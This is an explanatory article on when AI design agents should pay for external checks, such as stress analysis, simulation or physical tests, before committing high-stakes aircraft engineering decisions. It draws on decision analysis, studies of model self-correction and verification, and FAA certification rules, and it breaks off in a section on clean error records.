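# Training Language Models to Check High-Stakes Engineering Decisions with External Tools

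## What it means for a model to check an engineering proposal

Engineers now use large language models, which are computer programs that produce text, to propose designs and answer questions about them. A model that proposes a design can rely on what it learned in training or pay for an external test, such as a simulation or a physical experiment. Researchers study how training affects that choice and how it might lead a model to run the test when a mistake would have serious consequences. Most of their experiments use trivia, mathematics and computer code, where a wrong answer does little damage. In aircraft design, a wrong decision can affect much of a project before anyone finds it, and the tests that would reveal it cost anywhere from almost nothing to millions of dollars.

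### A thinner wing fitting

Suppose a design team asks an AI system to reduce the weight of a wing fitting, a metal lug that passes load from the wing's main beam (the spar) into the structure next to it. The system proposes machining the lug down from 12 mm to 10 mm thick. Textbooks contain many similar lugs, and the system estimates a very high chance that the thinner one will hold. It can either run a stress analysis first or *commit*, which means presenting the decision as final so that others build on it. Once it commits, the drawing goes out, a colleague sizes the bolts to match, and a supplier orders metal. If the lug is too weak and nobody ran the analysis, the team has an *unchecked error*, a wrong decision committed without a test that could have caught it.

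The system's confidence comes from a language model. Developers build one by adjusting a very large set of numbers, the weights, until the program predicts the next fragment of text well across an enormous body of writing. Whatever the model can answer from those weights alone is its *internal knowledge*. For the lug, that includes the strength of common aluminium alloys, the usual formulas and a rough sense of how thick such parts usually are. The same process produces both right answers and fluent wrong ones. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Real-World Engineering Tasks*, Heesch, Eilermann and colleagues (2025) put more than 100 production-engineering questions to four models, repeated each question, and counted only the worst reply, because engineering needs reliability. On the test of keeping a consistent picture of a factory, GPT-4o did best, averaging between 0.85 and 0.95 out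 of 1 on the different parts, but the researchers still judged the models short of what engineering requires. Much stronger models have since replaced all four, but scoring by the worst reply remains a sensible way to judge answers about a part that has to hold every time.

A model uses other software through *tool calls*. It writes a structured request, and the *harness*, the software around the model, runs the requested program and adds the result to the text the model continues from. An *agent* is a model that works in a loop of such calls until the task is done. Jimeno Altelarrea, Gupta and Riaz (2026), in *AI Assistant for Rapid Modelling and Design of Aircraft*, connected GPT-4.1 to aircraft-design software. When they asked for a T-tail, which has the horizontal tail on top of the fin, the agent called one tool to list the aircraft's components, another to shorten the fin from 10 m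 to 8 m, and a third to move the horizontal tail up to the new tip. In a plotting task, the agent requested a chart type that did not exist, received an error message listing the valid types, and corrected the request. Mistakes about geometry more often required a person's help to correct.

The three T-tail calls changed the design without testing whether the new tail would carry its loads or control the aircraft. An agent can therefore make many tool calls and still commit an untested design. An *external check* is a test of the proposal by something other than the model. A drawing program that accepts a dimension does not provide an external check, because it doesn't test the proposal.

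Developers commonly train agents by *reinforcement learning*. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Under an *outcome reward*, the score depends only on whether the final answer is right. An attempt that guesses the right thickness for the lug therefore earns the same score as one that finds it by running a stress analysis.

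### The ladder of checks

Engineers rank their methods by *fidelity*, how closely a method reproduces the design's real behaviour. Higher-fidelity methods cost more money, as Mukhopadhaya (2022) explains in *Probabilistic Analysis of Aircraft Using Multi-Fidelity Aerodynamics Databases*, because nobody would use a worse method if a better one were also cheaper. Design teams rely on cheap methods early, while the shape is still changing, and move to expensive ones before they pay for a prototype.

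At the bottom is a formula that an engineer can work by hand. For a lug pulled straight along its length, the average stress beside the bolt hole is

stress = P / ((w − d) × t)

where P is the load, w the width of the lug, d the diameter of the hole and t the thickness. Going from 12 mm to 10 mm raises that stress by 20%, and the engineer compares the result with the strength of the alloy. The answer is an average, though, and cracks tend to start where the stress peaks, at the edge of the hole. The formula also takes P as given and assumes that it pulls in line with the lug.

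Finding P requires a model of the wing. A beam model treats the wing as a line with a certain stiffness and gives the load at the fitting, but it does not represent the hole. The air loads can come from a vortex-lattice program, which solves a simplified set of flow equations. Mukhopadhaya used one called AVL for 17,160 calculations of how a single airliner design responds to its control surfaces. These programs ignore the viscosity of air and cannot model flow separation, where air breaks away from the surface, as in a stall, so they are least reliable at steep angles and large control deflections.

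Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) divides the air around the aircraft into millions of cells and solves fuller equations in each. The industry's usual version, RANS, replaces turbulence with an approximate model and most often treats the flow as steady. It works well while the air stays attached to the wing. *Sensitivities of Free-Air RANS and DDES Methods on the High-Lift NASA CRM* (2024) covers the harder case of an airliner shape in its high-lift configuration, close to the most lift the wing can give. In that case, only a method that computes the larger eddies directly, which needs more computation, significantly improved the predicted flow.

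Finite-element analysis divides the part into small elements and calculates how each one deforms under load. It is the natural check for the lug because it can show the peak stress at the hole and the effect of an off-centre load. According to an engineer writing in Aerospace America, the software assembles millions of equations for a high-performance computer to solve. The same engineer warned that simulation tools could not accurately capture how carbon-fibre structures fail once loads exceed the design limits, which matters if the lug bolts to a carbon-fibre spar.

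Physical tests pick up effects that the equations leave out. Wind tunnels measure the forces on a model in real air, including those caused by flow separation, and they work well alongside simulation. According to a separate article in Aerospace America, adding CFD to tunnel tests made NASA's analysis of its Orion spacecraft much more refined. Structural tests also progress in stages, which CompositesWorld's *Aerocomposite material certification* traces from coupons, which are small samples of material, through elements, sub-components and components to the whole airframe. CompositesWorld's *Composites testing as part of a building block approach, Part 2* lists sub-component tests for a composite wing, including one of the joint between a metal lug and a composite spar, which closely resembles the fitting in the example. Such a test can expose a poor fit or an unexpected way of breaking,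 but only under the loads that the laboratory applies. European guidance quoted in Airbus' *Smart(er) testing* (2015) accepts finite-element methods for complex structures only when full-scale tests have validated them.

Flight test comes last and tests the whole aircraft at once. In one certification manoeuvre, which Mukhopadhaya simulated, an airliner with a failed engine must roll from a 30° bank on one side to a 30° bank on the other within 11 seconds. Passing shows that the whole aircraft has enough control, but gives little idea of how much spare strength a single lug has. If the aircraft fails, the team finds out when changes are most expensive. Certifying even the smallest category of aircraft, with three seats or fewer, costs about $1 million, according to an estimate in a magazine from Siemens, which sells engineering software.

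The published figures for time and money come from different projects and years, so they give only orders of magnitude. A core-hour is one processor core running for one hour.

| Check | Reported time or cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Vortex-lattice calculation | A few seconds | Mukhopadhaya |
| Steady CFD of an airliner in high-lift configuration | 32,000 to 37,000 core-hours, or two to three days on 576 cores | *Sensitivities of Free-Air RANS and DDES Methods on the High-Lift NASA CRM* |
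| Time-varying CFD of the same aircraft | 300,000 to 360,000 core-hours, or one to three weeks on 576 to 1,920 cores | *Sensitivities of Free-Air RANS and DDES Methods on the High-Lift NASA CRM* |
| Wind-tunnel test | Perhaps $1 million for a detailed metal model, plus up to $20,000 an hour for the tunnel | Aerospace America |
| Flight test | 900 hours on three aircraft, for one Boeing 787-10 programme | Siemens |

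An agent working on the lug can run only the less expensive checks by itself. It can apply the formula at once and send a finite-element job to a computer, but a joint test needs a laboratory, a budget and someone's approval. A more expensive check is also not necessarily better suited to the question. Three weeks of airflow simulation would refine the estimate of the load on the lug but would not show whether 10 mm of metal can carry it.

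### Why rereading an answer is not an external check

Asking the model to review its own answer takes less effort than any of these options. This sometimes catches an arithmetic mistake, but the model uses the same weights for the review, so it still lacks any knowledge it was missing the first time. If it wrongly assumed that the load pulls in line with the lug and starts the review from the same assumption, it will find no error in the calculation.

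*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence. In its experiments, a model answered a question, reviewed its own answer, and then answered again using the review. On a sample of school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. When the experimenters used the true answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right, accuracy rose to 97.5%. The model could fix some mistakes when outside information identified them, but without that information it also changed correct answers to wrong ones.

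Later work complicates this picture. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, ran 29 openly available models through the same kind of second pass. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 settings on a yes-or-no reading test and in 10 of 28 on school mathematics, so on mathematics it more often helped or did no harm. One small model, Llama-3.1-8B, gained 25.5 percentage points there, even though it overturned 19.1% of the answers it had first got right. Zhang's accounting shows why a weak model has more to gain. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and h the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

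change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × h

Suppose a model is right 99% of the time and repairs 35% of its errors, the rate for Llama-3.1-8B on the mathematics problems. Revision then raises accuracy only if it spoils fewer than about 0.35% of the right answers. In the six cases for which Zhang tabulates full counts, the lowest rate of spoiling was 1.4%. A more accurate model may well spoil fewer, but the model in the lug example is nearly always right, so it can spoil very few before revision lowers its accuracy.

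A reviewer that only accepts or rejects answers avoids rewriting good ones, but it tends to be too lenient. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 open models judge solutions from themselves, from other models in the same family and from other families. They measured the gain as the share of accepted answers that were correct minus the share of all answers that were correct. The gain was smallest when models judged their own work and largest when the judge came from another family. The more a model's solutions resembled the judge's own, the more likely the judge was to accept wrong ones. Training for step-by-step reasoning made models more likely to accept their own errors. Self-review gained little partly because the strongest families already reconsidered their work while solving, in 73% to 96% of their outputs, which left fewer errors for a separate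 review to find.

The type of question matters too. Lu and colleagues found the largest gains in mathematics and logic puzzles, and smaller gains on questions that depend on recalled facts, because judging such an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it. In the lug problem, a review could plausibly catch an error in the stress formula, but it may be less likely to catch a wrong assumption about the load, which is closer to a recalled fact.

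Models overlook errors that they are able to correct, so missing knowledge cannot be the whole explanation. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how models handle errors in their own output with how they handle errors presented as somebody else's, and found an average shortfall of 64.5% on their own errors. A fresh copy of the model, shown the proposal without the conversation that led to it, might therefore catch some of the errors that self-review misses, though it still has the same weights.

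A different model is a more independent reviewer, and it adds more when its mistakes differ more from the first model's. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. A review by a fresh copy of the model that wrote them and a review by another developer's model together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by fresh copies found 42.7%. Two reviews by the outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the advantage may come as much from the outside model's ability as from its independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

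None of these experiments involved the strength of a part, so their percentages should not be applied to that problem. The mechanism should still apply, since it depends only on the reviewer sharing knowledge with the author. A finite-element program computes the stress in the lug from the equations of mechanics, whatever answer the model expected. The agent still chooses the loads and supports, so some of its assumptions can still affect the result.

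### Checking too little and checking too much

An agent that checks too little will sooner or later commit a lug that does not hold, which can do damage even without causing a crash. Silva, Marsh and colleagues warn in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation and In-Context Prompted Large Language Models in Aircraft Engineering* that wrong information in the design process can be enormously expensive, especially through project delays. They made half of their 80 aircraft engineering test questions impossible to answer from the supplied text, because a tool that always attempts an answer does harm in a design office.

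The harm from checking too much is less obvious. Fifty small changes to a wing, each sent for a steady CFD run at 32,000 core-hours, would use 1.6 million core-hours, most of them spent confirming decisions that were already correct. Engineers would wait days for trivial answers, and they would soon switch the checks off or stop using the agent. The right amount of checking depends on the compute and time a check takes, the chance of an error and the damage an error would do. A fixed instruction to check everything, or nothing, accounts for none of these. Training therefore has to produce a model that judges well how much to check each decision, including when its confidence in the answer is very high.

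## When a check is worth its cost

An agent should check a design decision when committing to it immediately would cost more, on average, than checking first. This average, called the *expected cost*, is the sum of each possible cost multiplied by its probability.

### The break-even error rate

Let e be the probability that a proposal is wrong, and L the loss if the team commits to a wrong proposal without noticing. If the team commits without checking, its expected loss is e × L.

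A team that checks first pays c for the check whatever happens. If the proposal is wrong, the check catches the error with probability d, and the team pays R to rework the design instead of losing L. With probability 1 − d the check misses the error and the team still loses L. If the proposal is right, the check raises a false alarm with probability f, and the team pays R for rework it did not need. The expected cost of checking first is therefore

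c + e × d × R + e × (1 − d) × L + (1 − e) × f × R

Checking is the better choice when this total is smaller than e × L. Rearranging gives

e × d × (L − R) > c + (1 − e) × f × R

On the left is the saving from errors that the check catches, and on the right are the price of the check and the cost of false alarms. Solving for e gives the *break-even error rate*, the probability of error above which the check is worth its cost:

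break-even e = (c + f × R) / (d × (L − R) + f × R)

If rework and false alarms cost little, this shortens to c / (d × L).

Suppose a stress analysis costs $50,000 and catches 90% of errors. If a wrong lug would ground a fleet and cost $2 billion, the analysis pays once the probability of an error exceeds about 0.0028%, or one in 36,000. If it would only ruin a test rig and cost $100,000, the analysis pays only above about 56%. If a model is 99.9% sure of its answer and that confidence is accurate, the analysis would prevent an average of $1.8 million in losses in the fleet case and $90 in the test-rig case. The model should therefore run the analysis for the fleet but not for the test rig, even though its confidence and the tool are the same, so an instruction to "check when unsure" is not enough.

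A less expensive check can still be worth its cost for the test rig. If working the hand formula costs $20 and catches 30% of errors, the same model should use it whenever the probability of an error is above about 0.07%. Rework and false alarms also matter more when the stakes are low. With a rework cost R of $20,000 and a false-alarm rate f of 5%, the break-even error probability for the stress analysis rises from 56% to 70% in the test-rig case and barely changes in the fleet case.

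### What information is worth

This inequality is a simple case of information value theory, which Ronald Howard set out in a 1966 paper, reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984). Howard defined the value of information as the expected result of acting with it, minus the expected result of the best action without it. Information is therefore worth nothing if the team would make the same decision whatever it learned, as the University of Illinois' engineering decisions course, *ECE 307*, teaches.

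Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract. Its own cost could be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2, with all values equally likely. The best bid is 1.25, which gives an expected profit of 27/96. Howard then imagined a clairvoyant who could reveal one of the unknowns. Learning its own cost would add 1/96 to the company's expected profit, while learning the rival bid would add 27/96. The rival bid is only twice as uncertain as the cost, but knowing it is much more useful because the company can then bid just below it or stay out.

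A real test can't be worth more than a perfect one, which would catch every error. If a model has an error rate of 0.1% and $100,000 is at stake in a decision, even a perfect test of that decision is worth at most $100.

In 1968, James Matheson extended the example by expressing profits in dollars and pricing several ways the company could learn about its own cost.

| Option | Expected profit before paying for it | Price | Net |
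|---|---|---|---|
| Decide now | $281,250 | $0 | $281,250 |
| Monte Carlo simulation with three random samples | $283,520 | $1,450 | $282,070 |
| Complete analysis | $284,722 | $3,000 | $281,722 |
| Prototype that reveals the cost exactly | $291,667 | $20,000 | $271,667 |

The prototype gives the best information but has the worst net result. A rough simulation has the best net result because it captures part of the benefit for very little money. By the same reasoning, the team should move to a more accurate, more expensive engineering check only if the extra accuracy could change the design enough to justify the added cost.

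Howard's definition also covers a case that the inequality gets wrong. The inequality assumes that the team will commit the 10 mm lug if nobody checks it, but the team could keep the 12 mm one. Suppose the lighter lug would save $30,000 in fuel, with an error rate of 0.1% and $2 billion at stake. The expected loss from committing it unchecked is $2 million, so without a check the team should keep the 12 mm lug. A perfect check would let the team save the $30,000 almost every time, so it is worth slightly less than $30,000. If the check costs $50,000, the agent should drop the lighter lug without running it.

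### Long chains of decisions

An agent that designs a wing makes many decisions, and each builds on earlier ones. If each step is right with probability 1 − e and nobody notices mistakes, all n steps are right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. At 99% per step, all of a hundred steps are right only 37% of the time.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, proved how much it costs to make such a chain reliable. Without any signal of correctness, an agent can only ask the model the same question repeatedly and combine the answers, for example by taking the most common one. For some problems, the number of model calls must then grow at least in proportion to

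n × log(n/δ) / γ²

where δ is the chance of failure that the agent will accept for the whole chain, and γ is how far the right answer leads the most common wrong one. The proof uses problems in which a wrong step never shows up in later steps. A wrong load on the lug can behave in much the same way, since every later calculation runs normally. The method also requires the right answer to be the most common. If the model usually gives the same wrong answer, asking again makes that answer look more certain.

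A perfect check at every step removes the logarithm. The agent retries each step until the check accepts it, and the expected cost, counted in model calls, is

n × (1 + c) / (1 − e)

with c now the price of a check relative to one model call. For a hundred steps at 99% accuracy, with checks that cost the same as a call, that comes to about 202 calls and no errors. The price per step no longer rises with the length of the chain.

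Real checks miss errors, and Zhao and colleagues covered that case too. If each step must pass t checks whose mistakes are independent, the odds that an accepted step is wrong are

e / (1 − e) × ((1 − d) / (1 − f))ᵗ

If e is 1%, d is 90% and f is 5%, one check per step cuts the chance of at least one error in a hundred steps from 63% to about 10%, and two checks per step cut it to about 1%.

An agent can also save money by checking several steps together and redoing the whole batch if the check fails. The best number of steps between checks is roughly the square root of c/e, where c is the cost of a check in model calls and e is the fraction of steps that are wrong. When a check costs as much as four model calls and 1% of steps are wrong, this gives 20 steps, and the exact formula gives 18. Zhao and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-6 Astra with 16-step arithmetic problems, in which the model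 got about 4.9% of steps wrong. Without checks, it solved 51 of 100 problems correctly. With a program checking every fourth step, it failed on one problem in 100, at the cost they had forecast.

The formulas assume a constant error rate, but the rate in the arithmetic test varied sharply from one problem state to another. They also assume that redoing a batch only means repeating its model calls. In engineering, going back after a supplier has cut metal is far more expensive, so an agent should check more often than the square-root rule suggests, and always before a step that nobody can undo.

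### Choosing among checks of different price

The inequality requires values for d and f, which a team adopting a new tool may not know. In *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, Hajihashemi and Shen (2026) present a method that learns these values during use. Their method uses a pool of inexpensive, unreliable verifiers and one expensive *oracle*, which they assume is always right.

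For each answer, the method picks one inexpensive verifier at random, favouring those that have done well for their price. The verifier scores the answer, and the method adjusts that score according to how many of the model's other attempts agree with the answer. It accepts the answer if the score is above an upper threshold, rejects it if the score is below a lower one, and calls the oracle if the score falls in between. It also sends a small random share of the accepted and rejected answers to the oracle. Without these audits, a verifier that gave wrong answers high scores would never be corrected. After each oracle call, the method adjusts the thresholds and the odds of picking each verifier.

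Hajihashemi and Shen proved two guarantees. The first is that, with high probability, the share of wrong answers accepted and the share of right answers rejected both stay below chosen targets plus a margin that shrinks as data accumulate. This holds even if the questions change in difficulty. The second is that the average penalty per answer, which combines price with disagreement with the oracle, approaches that of the best single verifier in the pool.

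In the experiments, GPT-4o-mini answered questions in mathematics, logic and trivia, and two small Qwen models served as verifiers at a tenth and a fifth of the oracle's price. Both targets were 20%. On the MATH benchmark, the method accepted 16.5% of wrong answers, while the two verifiers accepted 76.6% and 58.5% when each was used without the other and with the oracle as backup. The method also cost less, at 0.31 oracle calls per answer compared with 0.37 and 0.34. It chose the cheaper verifier 55% of the time on easy problems and 19% of the time on hard ones.

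For an engineering team, the oracle might be a structural test, and the inexpensive verifiers a hand formula and a coarse simulation. The random audits would carry over well, since a team cannot learn what its simulations miss unless it sometimes tests designs that passed. The error targets would not carry over well, because the method counts every wrong answer equally. Accepting 20% of wrong answers amounts to a d of 80%, whether the errors are in cabin brackets or wing fittings. A team would need separate targets for errors that cause different levels of damage. It would also have to allow for mistakes by the oracle, which was a language model, GPT-4o, on two of the four datasets.

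### When the inputs are unreliable

The inequality is easiest to apply when e is large enough to measure, but aircraft decisions often depend on extremely small values of e. A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to these values. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) tested six open models on extracting data, answering questions and sorting text. Average confidence ranged from 74% to 97%, while error ranged from 3% to 80% depending on the dataset. Newer models may do better, but the fleet example requires distinguishing an error rate of 0.001% from one of 0.01%, which would take a very large number of trials.

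Careful reasoning doesn't remove the problem. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability of a failure is

P(failure) = P(failure if sound) × P(sound) + P(failure if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the report contains a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand that the disaster happens if it does, the overall chance of disaster is about one in a million, almost all of it from the possible flaw. Flaws are also common. Ord and colleagues cited an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They also cited a survey that found errors in about 11% of statistical results in two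 leading journals.

The same sum can reverse the decision about the lug. Suppose the model's reasoning implies an error rate of 0.001%, which is low enough to commit without the $50,000 analysis even with $2 billion at stake. If there is a 0.1% chance that the reasoning rests on a wrong load, and a wrong load would make the lug too weak one time in ten, the error rate rises to about 0.011%, more than four times the break-even rate. Very small estimates of e are therefore the least reliable, and correcting them nearly always favours checking.

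The value of d should describe the errors that this particular model makes, so a figure from a general test set can also mislead. A finite-element program might catch 90% of the mistakes in such a set. But if half of the agent's errors are wrong loads, and the agent gives the same wrong loads to the program, the program catches only 45% of its errors. The break-even rate in the fleet case doubles to 0.0056%, so the analysis is usually still worth buying, but the remaining risk rises from 10% of the original to 55%. Running the program again with the same loads would barely reduce that risk. As Ord and colleagues noted, a second argument adds safety to the extent that it is independent of the first, and here that requires getting the loads from a different source.

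The last doubtful input is L, which has no agreed price when people could die. In a 1980 paper in the same collection, Howard asked how much money a person would want for accepting an extra one-in-10,000 chance of their own death. Someone who would accept no less than $1,000 values small risks at $10 million per death. This rate applies only to small risks, since hardly anyone would accept certain death for $10 million. Another paper in the collection, on nuclear design, shows that a project gets the most safety for its money by using the same value of life throughout.

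A rough estimate of L is often enough. If L could be anywhere from $200 million to $20 billion, the break-even error rate for the $50,000 analysis is 0.028% at the low end and 0.00028% at the high end. A model that is wrong 0.1% of the time should run the analysis in either case. A more precise estimate of L matters only when e falls between those two rates.

Without a limit on L, however, an agent with this rule could justify any check by imagining a worse accident. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on judging extreme risks, discusses a related objection philosophers call "Pascal's mugging": if tiny probabilities count, a large enough claimed disaster could prohibit almost anything. Engineers can keep the agent from inflating L by basing it on accidents the part could plausibly cause and having someone other than the agent set it.

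### Lowest average cost or a limit on catastrophe

Minimising expected cost treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $2 billion as equal to a certain loss of $2 million. A manufacturer that could survive the smaller loss but not the larger one has good reason to consider the gamble worse. Howard argued in a 1967 follow-up to the bidding example that few decision-makers would be content with averages alone. In that example, learning the lowest rival bid doubled the company's expected profit but also created a one-in-16 chance of a loss, which had been impossible before.

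A team can instead cap the probability of catastrophe and find the least expensive way to stay within the cap. Suppose the error rate is 0.1%, $2 billion is at stake, and the team can buy several independent checks, each costing $50,000 and catching 90% of the remaining errors. The first saves an average of $1.8 million, the second $180,000 and the third $18,000. A team that minimises expected cost stops after two, with an error rate of 0.001%. A team that must keep the rate at or below one in a million also buys the third, although it costs more than it saves on average. On cost alone, the third check is worth buying only if L, the amount at stake, is at least $5.6 billion, so the cap has the same effect as assigning a larger loss to a catastrophe.

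A cap also has an ethical justification. In the 1980 paper, Howard argued that nobody may impose a risk of death on another person above a limit set by society, unless that person consents. Passengers have no say in the thickness of a lug. A cap protects them even when the manufacturer's cost calculation would favour a larger risk, though someone still has to choose its level.

Applying a cap to a language model is difficult. Kotte studied a method called conformal risk control, which uses a set of questions with known answers to find a confidence threshold. Above the threshold, the share of errors should stay under the cap, and below it the model abstains, where an engineering agent would run a check. When the model's overall error rate μ exceeds the cap α, it must abstain on at least this share of questions:

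(μ − α) / (M − α)

M, the largest possible loss on one question, equals 1 when answers are either right or wrong. In that case, a model that is wrong 24% of the time must withhold at least 15.6% of its answers to keep the error rate among the rest to 10%. It can withhold that few only if the 15.6% of answers it is least confident in are all wrong. If its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong, it must withhold every answer. An engineering agent in that position would have to check every decision the cap covers.

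The threshold also depends on new questions resembling the ones used to set it. In 16 cases where the model's error rate was above the cap, Kotte applied a threshold set on one dataset to another, and in 14 of them the threshold failed to keep the error rate under the cap. A new aircraft type or material could change the questions in a similar way, so a threshold set on earlier projects would not reliably limit errors on the next one.

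### Wasted checks and delayed designs

One argument against compulsory checking is that most checks change nothing. In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) measured this for an agent that answers questions about images with tools such as text recognition and object detection. They asked for its best answer immediately before and after each of 15,782 tool calls. The call corrected a wrong answer 11.8% of the time, spoiled a right one 9.9% of the time, and made no difference to whether the answer was right in the other 78.3%. In theory, information never has negative value, as the University of Illinois course teaches, but that assumes the person or model using it weighs it correctly. This agent sometimes gave up a correct answer because a tool was wrong.

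Liu and colleagues then trained a small program to decide whether each proposed tool call should go ahead. It cut the amount of text the agent processed to 64–69% of the original, with little change in average accuracy. Most of the checks it skipped on questions about pictures were therefore unnecessary.

In aircraft design, a check can be worth running even when it changes nothing. At the break-even rate in the fleet example, the $50,000 analysis catches an error about once in 40,000 uses. The other 39,999 uses confirm the design or miss an error. Together, the 40,000 analyses cost $2 billion, the same as the loss that the one catch prevents. An agent that learned to skip checks because they rarely changed its answer would skip this analysis too.

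Delay is a more serious objection when the new design is safer than the old one. Suppose the proposal replaces a fitting that tends to crack, and each week of keeping the old part has an expected loss of $100,000. A three-week check then costs $350,000 rather than $50,000, and the break-even rate in the fleet case rises from 0.0028% to about 0.019%. The inequality still applies as long as c includes the harm done by waiting. A model with an error rate of 0.1% should still check, while one with a reliably established rate of 0.01% should release the safer part.

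Teams can also reduce the effort per decision by checking several together. A single airflow simulation could be enough to approve many small changes to a wing. If the simulation shows a problem, engineers have to search for the change that caused it, so this works best for changes that are easy to reverse.

Whether a check is worth its cost under the inequality depends on whose losses are included in L. The manufacturer pays for the analysis, while passengers and airlines bear much of the harm from a failure. If the manufacturer counts only its own losses, it will set L too low and conclude that too few checks are worth their cost.

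## Why aircraft safety rules do not accept confidence as evidence

Aviation law already limits the probability of a catastrophe. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approve new aircraft types through *certification*, in which the manufacturer has to show that a design meets detailed rules. For airliners, US Section 25.1309 covers systems such as flight controls, and Section 25.307 covers structure, including the wing fitting. Both allow analysis and engineering judgement, but the manufacturer has to show the authority why it should trust these methods, and a designer's confidence is not enough, whether the designer is a person or a language model.

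### One in a billion per flight hour

The current text of Section 25.1309 comes from the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024). A catastrophic failure condition, which would kill two or more people and usually destroy the aircraft, must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from a single failure. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which advises manufacturers on how to comply, gives approximate numbers for each level of severity.

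| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

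The figure of one in a billion dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore limited Concorde's systems to one severe accident per 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard to test that limit was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, one per billion flight hours. The FAA has kept this rough figure because aircraft designed with it and its accompanying rules have been acceptably safe.

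A calculated failure probability below one in a billion is not enough for approval. Manufacturers must also assume that any single component can fail during a flight, however unlikely, and show that the result would not be catastrophic. The FAA makes an exception for failures that any experienced person would agree could not happen, but manufacturers may not use a probability to argue for the exception. A low calculated probability also does not satisfy the rule if experience shows that the failure can occur.

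Manufacturers must justify their assumptions too. If they cannot validate a critical assumption, the FAA advises them to build in extra margin or show that the conclusion does not depend on that assumption. This addresses the problem Ord and colleagues described, that a tiny calculated probability is only as reliable as the argument used to calculate it.

For a simple, conventional system, experienced engineers can sometimes judge a catastrophic failure to be extremely improbable without calculating anything. They must base that judgement on facts that others can examine, such as backup components, the separation between them and the reliability record of the technology.

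### Failures in flight and errors in design

The one-in-a-billion limit applies to failures per flight hour, not errors per design decision. Suppose a model gets 0.1% of its decisions about some part wrong, and each wrong decision leads to one catastrophic failure per million flight hours. Averaged over all the decisions, the failure rate is one per billion flight hours, which equals the limit. But the manufacturer copies each decision onto every aircraft of the type, so a wrong decision gives the whole fleet a failure rate 1,000 times the limit. If the fleet flies 10 million hours a year, that means about ten catastrophic failures a year until somebody grounds it.

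The FAA distinguishes a *failure*, in which a component stops working as intended, from an *error*, which includes mistakes in requirements or design. Manufacturers can find errors in a simple system by testing it exhaustively. Complex systems have too many possible states for that, so manufacturers use *development assurance*, a planned programme of reviews and tests for finding and correcting errors. Designers must complete this programme however certain they feel, and its rigour depends on how much harm a malfunction could do.

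### When analysis can replace a test

Section 25.1309 does not apply to structural strength, so the wing lug falls under Section 25.307 and the rules around it. The eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, defines the *limit load* as the largest load expected in service. The *ultimate load* is normally 1.5 times as large. A structure must carry the limit load without harmful permanent deformation and the ultimate load for at least three seconds without failing.

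Suppose the 12 mm lug can carry exactly 1.5 times the limit load. By the average-stress formula, the 10 mm lug can carry only 1.25 times the limit load, so it violates the rule. It might still fly for years without cracking, because its strength exceeds any load engineers expect in service, so a clean service record would not reveal the mistake.

Under Section 25.307, a manufacturer has to prove the strength of the structure in every critical loading condition. It may rely on analysis only if experience has shown the method to be reliable for similar structures. Otherwise, it must run tests. The FAA's *Proof of Structure* (2014) accepts standard formulas where the path of the load through the structure is clear. It accepts finite-element analysis of complex structures only if full-scale tests have validated the analysis, which is the same condition as in the European guidance that Airbus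 quoted.

How much testing a part needs depends partly on how closely it resembles earlier ones. Structure with significantly different materials or load paths typically needs new tests up to ultimate load. A design similar to one already tested may need a few additional tests, and a near copy may need none. The FAA's example of a near copy is an aircraft that has become heavier, with thicker parts and larger fasteners to match. The 10 mm lug, by contrast, is thinner but carries the same load. If the original test used the 12 mm lug, the average stress is now 20% above the tested level, and the manufacturer would have to account for that difference before relying on the old test.

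The load used in a stress analysis also needs evidence. According to the eCFR, manufacturers must validate their load calculation methods with in-flight measurements unless they can show the methods are reliable. These measurements could expose an error in the load that the stress analysis would not detect.

Most of the evidence for a structure comes from analysis because, as the FAA acknowledges, proving everything by test is usually impractical. Tests show whether the analysis predicts correctly. If the two disagree, the manufacturer should find out why, even if the structure held. A language model that predicted the strength of parts could in principle earn trust the same way, through many comparisons with tests on similar structures, but its stated confidence in a single answer provides no such comparison.

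### How long a clean record would need to be

A developer might offer a long record of correct answers as a reason to skip checks. If a model's true error rate is p, its chance of answering n independent questions without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still plausible after a perfect record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

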